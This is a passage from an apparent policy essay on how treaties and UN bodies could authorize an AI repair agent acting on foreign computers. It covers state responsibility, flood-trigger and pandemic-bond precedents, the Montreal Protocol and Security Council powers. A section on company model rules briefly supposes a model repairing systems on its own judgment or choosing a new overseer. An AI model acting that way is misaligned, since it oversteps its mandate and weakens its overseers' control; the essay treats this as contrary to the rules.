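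One suggestion in *Treaty-Following AI* comes closer to letting an AI act on its own initiative. A treaty might require every party to deploy agents at home that monitor and police private agents' compliance with the treaty. A government still has to switch those agents on. The same arrangement would suit the repair agent. The treaty would oblige officials to give the order once a stated condition is met, and the agent would check each repair against the treaty's text. Officials could sign the order in advance, so that it takes effect as soon as somebody confirms an attack. People would then still assign the task, and a guiding treaty of the kind Maas and Olasunkanmi describe would set the limits of the agent's mandate.

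### Who answers for a broken clinic?

Suppose Peru has joined the treaty and a repair wipes a clinic's records in Lima. Attribution is the legal rule that determines which state or organization is responsible for an act.

If a Kenyan ministry runs the agent, the 2001 articles on state responsibility suggest that Kenya is responsible for what it does. A state is responsible for its own organs under Article 4, and for bodies it empowers to exercise governmental authority under Article 5. Under Article 7, this holds even if those organs or bodies exceed their authority or disobey instructions, so Kenya couldn't excuse itself by saying that the software went beyond its list. A state is also responsible for the conduct of anyone acting on its instructions or under its direction or control (Article 8), and for conduct it later adopts as its own (Article 11).

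One obstacle is the Commission's comment that an act of a state must involve "some action or omission by a human being or group". Some lawyers conclude that an AI's conduct can't count as an act of a state. Maas and Olasunkanmi reply that the phrase requires only some human involvement, which people will have provided by deploying, configuring and instructing the agent. They also see no need to make the agent a legal person, since that would weaken the link between the state and its agent. They recommend that the parties address attribution in the treaty, which seems wise while lawyers still disagree.

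If a company runs the agent on its own initiative, the agent's conduct normally doesn't count as the state's. The state still has a weaker duty to take reasonable care that nobody uses its territory to harm others. The clinic also has to find out whose agent it was. In *Architecture Without an Architect*, Chesterman (2026) calls for minimal transparency rules that keep AI systems' actions attributable to human, corporate or state actors. The repair agent could satisfy such rules by leaving a digital signature on every machine it changes.

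Under the International Law Commission's 2011 articles on the responsibility of international organizations, an organization is responsible for what its organs and agents do, even when they exceed their authority. The articles define an agent as an official, or another person or entity, that the organization charges with carrying out one of its functions. "Entity" may be broad enough to include an AI system run by the organization, although the drafters weren't thinking of software.

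States might instead lend the organization a system along with the engineers who run it. Under Article 7 of the 2011 articles, responsibility would then depend on who has effective control over the particular conduct. The Dutch Supreme Court considered this question for soldiers in 2013. It held the Netherlands responsible for the deaths of three men whom Dutch peacekeepers had sent out of their compound at Srebrenica in 1995, although the peacekeepers were serving under the United Nations. With software, a court would presumably look at who could change the instructions or stop a repair. A state that lent an agent but kept the sole ability to shut it down would struggle to deny responsibility.

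Even if everyone agrees on who acted, the clinic may still receive no compensation. International responsibility normally requires a wrongful act, and the treaty has made these repairs lawful. If a careful repair stays within its mandate but wipes the records, it may breach no obligation. A valid authorization can therefore leave the injured party worse off, unless the treaty also provides for compensation.

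The 1972 Space Liability Convention already requires a state that launches a satellite to pay for damage on the ground, whether or not it was at fault. After a nuclear-powered Soviet satellite scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada in 1978, the Soviet Union paid three million Canadian dollars, about half of Canada's claim. A repair treaty could copy this rule and have its members pay into a fund.

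The treaty would also need to provide a place to bring claims, because international organizations usually have immunity in national courts. UN peacekeepers brought cholera to Haiti in 2010, starting an epidemic that killed about ten thousand people. When victims sued the UN in the United States, an appeals court upheld its immunity in 2016.

### Whose instructions would the model follow?

Even a flawless mandate would work only if the model acted on it. As Chesterman points out, a few private companies decide which frontier AI systems to build, what safeguards to include, and when to release them. These companies also publish rules about whose instructions their models should follow.

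OpenAI revised its rules, called the Model Spec, in October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* asks for good judgment where instructions run out, and for faithfulness to human intent and oversight. OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the work, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, notes that the Spec is still the only source of root-level instructions, which developers and users can't override.

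That chain of command has no separate level for a treaty or the United Nations. An organization that ran the repair agent on an OpenAI model would give it orders as a developer or a user, with the same authority as any other customer. The treaty would still remove a reason for the model to refuse, because the root-level rules are partly meant to keep models from breaking applicable laws. Once Peru has written the treaty into its own law, closing a security hole on a computer in Lima is no longer an unlawful break-in.

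The Spec also discourages a model from acting on its own idea of the common good. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, not one it wants models to pursue autonomously. The October text, as Mowshowitz quotes it, warns against a model that privately decides "what future society should choose". So a model that began repairing the world's computers because it judged this beneficial would go against its rules, though it might not if it were following a lawful order.

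Another change in October made controlling side effects a default that users can explicitly override, according to Mowshowitz. The organization's officials would be the users, so relying on the model's defaults to protect neighbouring systems would be risky, and the treaty text should require that protection. OpenAI also acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the Spec, Newsroom America reported.

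Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, in the January 2026 version, has a similar structure. It lists Anthropic, businesses that build on Claude, and users as those whose instructions Claude should weigh, but no international body. Anthropic bases its final say on current laws and norms, which make it responsible for Claude's training and oversight, rather than on any special wisdom. A treaty could change those laws and norms, and with them the basis for Anthropic's final say. But Anthropic considers it dangerous for a model to choose a different overseer for itself, so Claude couldn't decide on its own to answer to the United Nations, and the change would have to come through Anthropic.

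Microsoft's draft code of conduct, which THE Journal described in September 2026, ranks human control above finishing a task. Models must accept shutdown, and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules. A repair agent that followed the code would stop halfway through a patch if an authorized person told it to. This is mostly reassuring, but a half-patched machine might not restart.

Companies can rewrite all of these documents at any time, so an organization with a ten-year mandate would want either a contract that fixes the model's rules for that period or a model that it trains and runs itself.

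## What do international bodies already let forecasts and AI systems set off?

International bodies have already agreed in advance to let computer output trigger some actions. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) alerts governments to methane leaks that an AI system usually spots first. The UN's emergency fund releases money when a flood forecast passes an agreed level. The World Bank once sold pandemic bonds that paid out when disease statistics satisfied a formula. The methane AI is the most sophisticated of these systems but has the least control over what happens, because people check every finding before anything is done. The flood forecast has more control, and the pandemic formula, which was little more than arithmetic, had the most.

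### An alert that two experts must approve

The methane detector imagined at the start closely resembles UNEP's Methane Alert and Response System, or MARS, which became operational in December 2023. *Responding to Satellite Notifications from the Methane Alert and Response System*, a guide that the International Energy Agency prepared with UNEP, explains the process. Coarse satellite sensors find regions where methane stays high, and sharper ones, with pixels about 30 metres across, help locate the facility. An algorithm scans each new image for possible plumes. At least two specialists then review each candidate independently. They check for cloud and smoke, and whether the plume fits the wind and the site's history. Analysts match the plume to a facility and a likely operator. UNEP then emails the government the coordinates, an estimated leak rate and pictures, usually within a week of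 the satellite's pass.

The AI flagged 80 to 85% of confirmed detections before an expert reviewed them, and it lets analysts process 12 to 15 times more data, according to UNRIC's *AI helping UN detect methane emissions* (2026). It can't send an alert, but it largely determines what the experts look at.

No government had to agree to the alerts, because the satellite images are public. A government can name an official or institution, called a focal point, to receive them, and 24 countries had done so by early 2026. Otherwise the alert goes to the country's permanent representative to UNEP, according to UNEP's *MARS frequently asked questions*. Thirty days after the alert, UNEP publishes the leak and states whether anyone has replied.

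Most of UNEP's leak alerts get no response. UNEP had issued more than 5,000 alerts across 33 countries by June 2026, and UNEP (2026) put the response rate at 13%. Only ten countries had reached 80%, UNEP's target for 2030. According to the IEA guide, countries with a focal point (a named contact) responded about nearly a third of their leaking sources in 2025, compared with 2% in the 14 countries without one. Naming a contact probably helps, but governments that name one may already have been more willing to respond.

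A reply also doesn't mean that the source has been fixed. Sustainability Online's *Action to address methane emissions continues to accelerate* (2026) reported that UNEP had confirmed action on 46 major sources in 13 countries by November 2026. Some of the fixes were simple. *Operational machine learning for remote spectroscopic detection of CH4 point sources* (2025) describes a Libyan oil field where the wind had blown out a flare and gas escaped until the operator relit it. In Kazakhstan, workers used soap foam to find a leaking valve. In both cases the operator's staff did the work, under the operator's existing rights over its equipment.

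The IEA guide says detections are "very rarely wrong", but UNEP's methane team, which runs the system, helped to prepare the guide. The guide also says that an alert may name the wrong operator. A mistaken alert wastes a site visit and might embarrass a company if nobody corrects it before publication.

### Money that a flood forecast releases

The UN's Central Emergency Response Fund (CERF) traditionally pays for help after a disaster, but in June 2020 it tried paying before one. Its plan for monsoon floods on Bangladesh's Jamuna River, *Anticipatory Humanitarian Action* (2020), specified in advance the forecast triggers, the sums, the agencies and their activities.

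The plan had two triggers. The first required a global flood model to show, ten days ahead, a more than 50% chance that the river's flow would exceed 100,000 cubic metres per second for three days. That would release the money and let agencies prepare. Agencies could hand out aid only after the second trigger, when the Bangladeshi government's forecasting centre predicted that the water would rise more than 0.85 metres above the official danger level within five days.

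*Flood 2020, Trigger Analysis Bangladesh* (Hassan, 2021) explains why the trigger was set at 0.85 metres above the danger level. At one metre above, water covers the floors of houses and families have to leave, which the planners judged serious enough to justify a payment. They set the trigger 15 centimetres lower because the five-day forecast is typically off by 15 to 30 centimetres.

The UN's Emergency Relief Coordinator approved the plan on June 26. The early trigger came on the afternoon of Saturday, July 4, and CERF launched its allocation within four hours. It released $5.2 million, according to the UN's Centre for Humanitarian Data. The later trigger came on July 11, and the river passed the mark on July 14, a day sooner than forecast. By the time the water became life-threatening, more than 220,000 people had received help, much of it in cash payments of about $53 per household.

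People still confirmed both triggers. A team led by the Bangladesh Red Crescent Society checked the forecasts twice a day, and on July 11 it consulted several other models to judge whether the water would stay high for three days. But once the team had confirmed a trigger, the plan allowed officials "no time or opportunity to make any changes" to it.

Bangladesh's own consent was less formal. The plan's cover lists endorsements from UN officials and agencies but none from the government. According to CERF (2025), the UN's senior official in a country usually requests such a plan and the Emergency Relief Coordinator endorses it. The government was still closely involved. Its forecasters supplied the later trigger, its danger level was the basis for the threshold, and its departments worked with the agencies. In effect, the government let organizations that already operated in the country hand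 out aid sooner.

The planners knew false alarms were likely. When Hassan ran the triggers on records going back to 1987, the early one went off five times, and the later one followed only twice, in 1988 and 2019. The early trigger also missed the floods of 2013, 2016 and 2017. The plan could tolerate such a poor record because errors would cost little. If the later trigger hadn't come by October 31, the agencies would have returned any money they hadn't spent on preparations. If both triggers had been wrong, some poor households would have received $53 without a flood.

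The payments seem to have worked. *The importance of being early*, by Pople, Hill and colleagues, found that recipients were better off during the flood and three months afterwards, and lost fewer assets. Near the flood's peak, even one day's difference in when the money arrived mattered. Effects on food were modest. An earlier version of the study, *Anticipatory Cash Transfers in Climate Disaster Response* by Pople, Dercon and colleagues (2021), found adults 7% and children 4% more likely to be eating better after three months. This is evidence for paying early, not specifically for automatic triggers, since an official with money at hand could have paid just as quickly. Settling everything beforehand mainly saves time. In Nepal, CERF later released $3.4 million six minutes after a flood trigger, according to OCHA, the UN's humanitarian coordination office.

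Across all funders, agencies activated such plans 146 times in 54 countries in 2025 and released almost $120 million, according to Anticipation Hub's *Anticipatory action reached 9.6 million people in 2025* (2026).

### The pandemic bonds

In 2017 the World Bank sold $320 million of pandemic bonds and arranged another $105 million of cover through similar contracts. Donors, mainly Japan and Germany, helped pay the high interest that investors earned. If an epidemic met preset conditions, the investors would lose some or all of their money and the Bank would pass it to the world's poorest countries.

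The Bank, its donors and the investors agreed on those conditions. Staff at AIR Worldwide, a catastrophe-modelling firm, checked them against figures from the World Health Organization but had no discretion. The investors had to pay if the figures met the conditions, and no official could make them pay otherwise, however bad the situation looked.

A coronavirus outbreak triggered a payment only if it was at least twelve weeks old, had killed a set number of people in developing countries, had spread across borders and was still growing. The twelve-week rule alone prevented any payment for Covid-19 before late March 2020, almost two months after the World Health Organization had declared an international emergency. On April 17, when the world had already counted more than two million cases, the firm confirmed that the outbreak met every condition, and about $196 million became available to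 64 countries.

An Ebola outbreak that began in eastern Congo in 2018 had already exposed the problem. It killed more than 2,000 people without triggering the bonds, because the terms required at least 20 deaths in a second country. A separate fund, which officials could release on their own judgment, paid out about $60 million.

The countries the bonds covered paid no premiums, and each government could take its share of the payout or direct it to an agency such as UNICEF. These countries had little say over the trigger but could affect it indirectly, because governments supplied the death counts and a country that tested few people would report few deaths.

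A false alarm would have cost investors their money and given health ministries funds for an epidemic that never came. The strict conditions made that very unlikely, but they also made the bonds slow to pay out. Investors wanted a trigger that would rarely go off, whereas CERF's donors had already given their money away. The bonds expired in July 2020, and the Bank dropped its plans for a second issue.

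### Has anyone approved machine action abroad?

None of these arrangements lets a machine change anything on another state's territory. MARS sends information, while CERF and the bonds moved money that people then had to spend. Governments have agreed in advance to receive both, but that is weak evidence that they would let an AI system enter their hospitals' computers. A government can ignore an email or decline a grant, but it might not learn of a bad repair until after the computer had broken.

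States accept foreign-run equipment that only monitors. The International Atomic Energy Agency keeps cameras and sensors in nuclear plants under agreements with the host countries, and some of these devices send data to the agency without an inspector present.

Aviation probably comes closest to letting a machine act. Large airliners carry a collision-avoidance system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft gets too near. In 2002 two aircraft collided over Überlingen in southern Germany, killing 71 people. An air traffic controller had told one crew to descend while their system told them to climb, and they obeyed the controller. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, then made it explicit that pilots must follow the system even when a controller contradicts it. On some Airbus models the autopilot can fly the manoeuvre itself. So states have agreed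 that a machine's instruction can override an air traffic controller's in their own airspace.

The agreement is narrow, though. The system moves only the aircraft that carries it, usually for less than a minute, and the pilots can take over. No international body appears to have approved anything like the repair agent in advance.

If states wanted to be the first, Bangladesh's two triggers would be a good model. The repair agent could prepare a patch and warn hospitals when there were signs that attackers were testing a security hole, since this does little harm if the attack never comes. It could change a machine only after a confirmed attack. The pandemic bonds show how such a trigger could fail. If the treaty required attacks in two countries, the agent could not repair machines in the first country's hospitals until a second country was attacked. If the treaty relied on governments' own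 reports, a ministry could keep the agent switched off by hiding an attack.

The cooling programme would be harder to run this way. CERF could ask for its unspent money back after a false alarm, but particles released into the stratosphere would stay there for a year or more.

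## What does the Montreal Protocol show?

States have used a treaty to protect the stratosphere before. In the 1970s scientists discovered that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, could drift into the stratosphere and destroy ozone, which shields the ground from ultraviolet light. Governments phased the gases out under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, and the ozone layer is slowly recovering. Under the Protocol, a vote can also impose tighter limits on a country that voted against them, which is rare in international law. States that wanted to jointly govern an AI's work would probably look to the Protocol first.

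### From a general promise to fixed cuts

The treaty came in two steps. The Vienna Convention of 1985 was a framework convention, which sets out only general duties. Its parties promised to do research and share information, but didn't agree to limit any gases. Two months after they adopted it, British scientists reported that a hole was opening in the ozone over Antarctica every spring. Governments signed the Protocol in September 1987.

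The 1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer required industrial countries to hold their consumption of five CFCs at the 1986 level, then cut it by a fifth from mid-1993 and by half from mid-1998. Later decisions required them to end it altogether by 1996. Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms per person a year could wait ten years before starting this schedule and had to end their consumption by 2010.

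The Protocol defines consumption as production plus imports minus exports. A country that makes 1,000 tonnes of CFC-11, imports 200 and exports 300 has consumed 900 tonnes. Officials can calculate this from factory and customs records without inspecting refrigerators. The Protocol also weights each gas by how much ozone it destroys. CFC-11 has a weight of 1 and CFC-115 a weight of 0.6, so 100 tonnes of CFC-115 count as 60 tonnes of CFC-11. A government can therefore choose which gas in the group to cut first.

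At least every four years, panels of experts review the science, the effects on health and the environment, and the technology. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel, whose members include many engineers from industry, reports which uses of a gas already have a workable substitute. That helps governments see what a proposed cut would cost before they vote on it.

### Paying some countries and shutting out others

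Developing countries had little reason to give up cheap refrigeration over damage that richer countries had mostly caused. In 1990 the parties agreed to set up the Multilateral Fund, through which industrial countries pay the extra costs of switching to substitutes, such as the cost of refitting a refrigerator factory. Developing and industrial countries have equal numbers of seats on the committee that runs the fund. China joined the Protocol in 1991 and India in 1992, after the parties had promised the money.

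The fund still depends on what donors will give. The technology panel estimated that the fund would need between $1.230 billion and $1.692 billion for 2027 to 2029, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). In November 2026 the parties settled on $695 million, of which only $360 million was new money, according to the Ozone Secretariat, the treaty's permanent office. The total is a little over half of the panel's lowest figure. The previous three-year package was just under $1 billion, according to IISD.

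Article 4 of the Protocol restricts trade with countries that stay out. Parties had to stop importing CFCs from non-parties within a year of the treaty taking effect, and later had to stop exporting CFCs to them. They also agreed to stop importing listed products containing CFCs from non-parties, including refrigerators and car air conditioners. Without these bans, a manufacturer could have moved to a country outside the treaty and sold the same goods back to the parties. The bans also meant that a country that stayed out to save money risked losing its supply of CFCs and its export markets. South Korea, which made CFCs and exported many goods that depended on them, joined in 1992.

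The parties can exempt a non-party from the trade bans if it shows with data that it is meeting the same limits. A government that doesn't want to join the treaty but cuts its CFCs anyway can therefore keep trading.

The effects of the bans and the fund are hard to separate because both began at about the same time, and many governments also worried about skin cancer. In 2009 the Protocol and the Vienna Convention became the first treaties in UN history that every state had ratified.

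### The vote that binds the losers

Scientists kept finding that the damage to the ozone layer was worse than negotiators had assumed when they set the original schedule of limits. If every tighter limit had needed a new round of ratifications, some countries would have kept the old limits for years. The negotiators had avoided this problem by including a faster procedure, called an adjustment, in Article 2(9) of the Montreal Protocol.

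The parties base an adjustment on the experts' assessments. They may change the weight assigned to a listed gas, or decide how much further to cut a gas that the Protocol already controls, and by when. The Secretariat must send out the proposal at least six months before the meeting that will consider it. The parties must make every effort to agree by consensus. They may vote only if that fails, and the proposal then needs two thirds of the parties present and voting, including a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the others. The decision binds all parties, including those that voted no. It takes effect six months after the UN Secretary-General sends out notice of it, unless the decision provides otherwise.

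Under the original 1987 protocol, the two-thirds majority had to represent at least half of the parties' total consumption of the gases, so the heaviest users, mainly the United States and Western Europe, could block a cut by voting together. An amendment agreed in London in 1990 replaced this rule with the requirement for two majorities, according to its text on the Ozone Secretariat's website.

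If 150 developing and 50 industrial countries all voted, which is roughly today's split, the developing countries could reach two thirds on their own. But 25 industrial countries could still block the proposal by denying it a majority among industrial countries. The developing countries hardly need their own separate majority, because if 75 of them refuse, at most 125 votes remain, fewer than the 134 needed. That requirement mattered more in 1990, when far fewer developing countries had joined.

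A government that loses such a vote has still consented in one sense, because it ratified a treaty that contains the voting procedure. It can also withdraw with a year's notice once it has been bound for four years, but Article 4 would then apply to it. Its own courts may not enforce what the parties later decide, as an American ruling of 2006 showed. The parties seem to have adopted every adjustment by consensus, so no government has yet had to make a cut it voted against. The voting rule may still have helped, since a country that knows it can lose a vote has less to gain by holding out for a better deal. But nobody has tested how a large country would behave after losing one.

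The procedure is fast by treaty standards. The parties adopted one set of adjustments in Vienna on December 7, 1995, and most of it took effect for every party on August 5, 1996, according to the United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (1996).

Adding a new kind of chemical takes an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. In October 2016, the parties adopted the Kigali Amendment to cut hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs). Manufacturers had turned to HFCs as substitutes for CFCs because HFCs do not destroy ozone, but they are powerful greenhouse gases. The amendment took effect in 2019, and by October 2026, 175 of the Protocol's 198 parties had ratified it, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026). The parties can vote to speed up cuts over a country's objection, but only for chemicals it has already agreed to limit, so they can't use such a vote to impose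 HFC limits on the other 23.

### Is the ozone layer recovering?

The parties have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances, as the head of the Ozone Secretariat told the November 2026 meeting. If current policies stay in place, ozone should return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO) reports these dates, from the last full UN assessment in 2022, in *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. Recovery takes this long because CFCs stay in the air for decades.

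The size of the ozone hole varies from year to year. In 2025 it was the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992, according to WMO (2026). In 2026 it was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring, with an average area of about 25 million square kilometres. Unusual winds had kept more of the Antarctic stratosphere cold. NOAA (2026), the American weather and ocean agency, still considers the recovery on track. NASA's Paul Newman estimated that the hole would have been up to 3.5 million square kilometres larger if the air still held as much ozone-depleting gas as in 2000.

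Judging what the treaty achieved means guessing what would have happened without it. In a 2009 simulation by Newman and colleagues, use of these gases kept growing by 3% a year, and the world lost about two thirds of its ozone by 2065. That scenario is probably too pessimistic, because some governments would have acted anyway. The United States had already banned most CFC spray cans in 1978. The economists James Murdoch and Todd Sandler argued in 1997 that countries wanted to make most of the early cuts, in the late 1980s, regardless of the treaty. Their argument is weaker for the later phase-out in poorer countries, where the fund paid for much of the work.

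The Protocol also has gaps. It doesn't limit feedstocks, the ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use up in making other chemicals, on the assumption that very little escapes. Rising feedstock emissions, together with space debris, could delay the ozone layer's recovery by up to a decade, according to research described in Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026). The parties postponed a decision on feedstocks in November 2025, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025* (2025).

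### The CFC-11 that nobody reported

By 2010 the Protocol had banned nearly all new production of CFC-11 everywhere, and governments were reporting almost none. In 2018 a team led by Stephen Montzka of NOAA reported that emissions had nevertheless risen by about 25% since 2012. The amount in the air was still falling, but much more slowly than it should have been.

The gas spreads around the planet, so finding the source required monitoring stations close enough to detect the gas before it dispersed. Stations on the islands of Jeju, South Korea, and Hateruma, Japan, recorded spikes when the wind blew from China. In 2019 a team led by Matthew Rigby traced about 7,000 tonnes a year of extra emissions to eastern China, mainly around Shandong and Hebei provinces. That explained roughly half the global rise, or somewhat more. Nobody has firmly located the rest, partly because large areas of the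 world have no stations nearby.

The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, contacted Chinese makers of insulating foam. Eighteen companies admitted to using CFC-11, which was cheaper than the legal substitutes and worked better. China's government inspected foam makers, shut down illegal production sites and promised better monitoring. By 2019 emissions from eastern China had fallen to about their earlier level, and global emissions had dropped by about 18,000 tonnes in a single year. The protocol's parties asked their experts for more research, but don't appear to have formally declared China in breach.

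Scientists detected the violation, and it largely stopped within about a year of the first report, which is encouraging. But it had gone on for about five years before that report, and the parties' own reports didn't show it. There is now a similar gap between atmospheric measurements of HFC-23, a very potent greenhouse gas, and what countries report. In November 2026 the parties responded by encouraging governments to share data voluntarily, according to the Ozone Secretariat. At the same meeting they failed to agree on new monitoring stations in regions that lack them.

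### Most treaties do worse

The Montreal Protocol is probably the most successful environmental treaty, so it is a risky basis for predicting how the next treaty will do. *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) reviews 224 studies of what treaties achieved and combines the results of the 82 better ones. Treaties on trade and finance were the only consistent exceptions. Those on the environment, human rights, humanitarian matters, shipping and security generally didn't achieve their aims.

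An average over studies can hide a few large successes, and it covers only the treaties that researchers chose to study. A treaty's effect is also hard to measure when the countries that join often already meant to comply. Still, the result gives reason to doubt that a signed treaty will change what governments do.

The review also helps explain why the Protocol did so well. Poirier and Hoffman, in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, advise policymakers to add enforcement mechanisms, and the 2022 review cast doubt on treaties that have none and don't regulate trade or finance. The Protocol regulates trade in the gases themselves and can penalize non-parties. There would be much less reason to expect an AI treaty to work if it contained only promises.

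### What an AI treaty could copy

The fund would carry over easily. Clinics in poorer countries run many of the old machines that the repair agent might break, and those countries' governments would be more willing to join if somebody else paid for replacements. The expert panels would carry over too, as long as they didn't all rely on the same AI model for their conclusions. They could examine the agent's logs, count the machines it broke and, before each vote, report which kinds of repair had gone badly.

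States could also copy the Protocol's rule requiring a majority in each of two groups. In the repair treaty, the groups could be the states that supply the AI and the states whose computers it enters. Neither group could then impose a change on the other. Under a simple majority of all states, countries with no part in running the agent could dictate how it works.

The adjustment vote needs more care. Under the Protocol, a country that loses such a vote has to impose tighter limits on its own factories. If the parties to the repair treaty voted to let the agent enter power stations as well as hospitals, an outvoted country would have to open its power stations to a foreign system, which is much more to agree to in advance. The treaty could let a vote remove tasks from the agent's list for everyone, while a new kind of task would apply only to states that accepted it, as with the Kigali Amendment.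 Weitzman's idea of requiring fewer votes to scale back an action than to expand it would suit this treaty well.

The procedure is also too slow for emergencies. It takes at least a year, with six months' notice before the meeting and a six-month wait after the decision. Attackers can exploit a new security hole within days, so the parties would have to vote on kinds of flaw in advance. For the cooling programme, a year would be quick enough for most changes to the maximum dose but far too slow for stopping the programme after a dangerous surprise, so emergency stops would need a separate rule.

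The CFC-11 case is a strong reason to have outsiders measure what the agent does. If the only record of its repairs came from the organization running it, governments would know as little as the parties to the Montreal Protocol did in 2017. Governments could let independent teams place test computers on the internet and check whether the agent touched anything beyond its list.

Trade measures would work for some AI actions and not for others. Parties to the repair treaty could refuse to import routers and hospital equipment with known security flaws, and exempt a country that fixed its machines without the agent. As with the Protocol's exception, countries would be penalized for leaving the danger in place rather than for refusing to sign. The cooling programme would give parties nothing comparable to withhold, because it would cool countries outside the treaty too. Parties could still cut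 off trade in other goods with a country that stayed out, but they would be punishing it for objecting to something they were doing to it.

### Where the comparison breaks down

The ozone negotiators had several advantages that an AI treaty might lack, including being able to set targets in tonnes. Software can count the security holes that the repair agent closes, but nobody can count the attacks it prevents, and there is no agreed way to weigh an hour of lost service at a clinic against a lower risk of attack elsewhere. The cooling programme would have a temperature target, but rainfall would matter as much to many countries. The ozone holes of 2025 and 2026 show how much weather can change the result from one year to the next, even when the cause is well understood. If a monsoon failed in the programme's second year, governments would argue about the reason long before anyone had enough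 data to identify it.

Substitutes also made the cuts easier to accept. People kept their refrigerators, and DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, could sell the replacements. Even for HFCs, substitutes existed for many uses by 2016. The cooling programme has no such substitute, but the repair agent has one of a sort, because a country can patch its own hospitals' systems. A treaty could therefore set a deadline and let each government choose between its own technicians and the agent, so refusing the agent would matter much less.

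The protocol was also easier to enforce because only a few dozen companies made CFCs, in large plants that inspectors could find. Few companies build the most advanced AI systems, so governments would also know whom to regulate at first. But anyone who obtains a copy of a repair agent can run it elsewhere within minutes, and doing so may leave no detectable trace like the one CFCs leave in the air.

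The most important difference is that the Protocol restrains states but doesn't authorize anyone to act on another country's territory. When scientists traced the CFC-11 to Shandong, no other party gained a right to enter a foam factory there and close it. Other parties could publish the measurements and put pressure on Beijing, and Chinese officials acted against the factories under Chinese law. The fund's money likewise goes only to countries that ask for it. The repair agent would need permission to act on a country's territory, which the parties to the Protocol never gave one another.

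The UN's ozone scientists already study how reflective particles in the stratosphere would affect the ozone layer, and NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026) includes the subject. But the adjustment vote under Article 2(9) covers only cuts in listed substances, so here too, even a unanimous vote couldn't authorize flights to release the particles.

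## What can the Security Council and other UN bodies authorize?

The UN Security Council could grant a right to enter foreign factories, which the parties to the Montreal Protocol never gave one another. Under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, the Council can bind every UN member, including those that object, and can authorize some states to use force on another's territory. In principle, it is the only existing body that could send the repair agent into a country whose government refuses to admit it.

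### From a threat to the use of force

Chapter VII works in steps, and the Council followed them closely after Iraq invaded Kuwait on August 2, 1990. Under Article 39, the Council must determine that a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression exists. It made that finding on the day of the invasion and demanded that Iraq withdraw. Four days later it banned nearly all trade with Iraq under Article 41, which covers measures short of armed force. Article 25 obliged every UN member to apply the ban, including Jordan, whose economy depended on Iraq. In November the Council authorized force, which Article 42 allows if the Council considers that milder measures have failed or would be inadequate.

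The Charter's drafters expected members to put troops at the Council's disposal, but members never did. The Council instead authorizes willing states to act, usually with the phrase "all necessary means" or "all necessary measures", and those states plan and run the operation. The Council would probably have to find an operator for an AI system in the same way.

A threat to the peace doesn't have to involve violence. Findings under Article 39 are fundamentally political, which leaves the Council a lot of latitude, according to *Maintaining International Peace and Security in the Age of Rapid Technological Change* (2026), a study by Security Council Report, an independent group that follows the Council's work. But in 1995 the UN's criminal tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that the Council is bound by the Charter that created it. No court has a general power to review the Council's decisions,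 though, so its members mostly judge for themselves whether they are complying with the Charter.

A binding decision needs nine of the fifteen votes, so the five permanent members need at least four others even when they agree, and any seven members can block a text by abstaining. A permanent member's abstention does not count as a veto, a practice that the International Court of Justice accepted in 1971. If it did, three resolutions would have failed: the one on the use of force against Iraq, on which China abstained, and those on Libya in 2011 and Gaza in 2025, on which China and Russia both abstained.

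### What the other UN bodies can do

The General Assembly can only make recommendations. In 1950 it adopted a procedure, known as Uniting for Peace, that lets it meet at short notice when a veto stops the Security Council from acting. It can then recommend collective measures, including armed force if there has been a breach of the peace.

In 1956, after Britain and France had vetoed resolutions on the invasion of Egypt, the Assembly used this procedure to create the first large UN peacekeeping force. The soldiers could enter Egypt because Egypt agreed. When Egypt withdrew its agreement in May 1967, the UN began pulling them out, and war with Israel broke out within three weeks. The Assembly controls the UN's budget, so it could pay for the repair agent, and governments could invite the agent in. But an Assembly mandate for the agent would have the same weakness as the one for the peacekeepers,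 because any of these governments could cancel its invitation in the middle of an attack.

The World Health Organization's assembly can adopt regulations that bind every member that doesn't reject them within a set period. The United States rejected a set of amendments on health emergencies this way in July 2025. Because countries that do nothing are bound, a regulation would bring more of them into a repair scheme than a treaty that each must ratify. But the organization can regulate only listed subjects, such as quarantine and the safety of medicines, and hospital software is not obviously one of them.

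### Five resolutions compared

The Council has used its powers in very different ways. In the table, votes are for, against and abstaining.

| Resolution | Vote | What it allowed or required | Limits | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 678, Iraq (1990) | 12–2–1 | States helping Kuwait could use "all necessary means" to free it and restore peace in the area | No force before January 15, 1991, if Iraq complied by then; no end date | A coalition freed Kuwait by the end of February 1991 |
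| 1540, weapons of mass destruction (2004) | 15–0–0 | Every state must outlaw and control the spread of these weapons to private groups | No permission to use force | States passed laws, unevenly |
| 1973, Libya (2011) | 10–0–5 | States could use "all necessary measures" to protect civilians, and enforce a no-fly zone | No foreign occupation force; no end date | Libya's government fell, and the Council ended the mandate after seven months |
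| 2177, Ebola (2014) | 15–0–0 | The Council called for aid and an end to travel bans | No permission to use force | Aid grew, but some travel bans stayed |
| 2803, Gaza (2025) | 13–0–2 | A new Board of Peace could govern for a time, and a force could use "all necessary measures" | Ends December 31, 2027; report every six months | Donald Trump chairs the Board |

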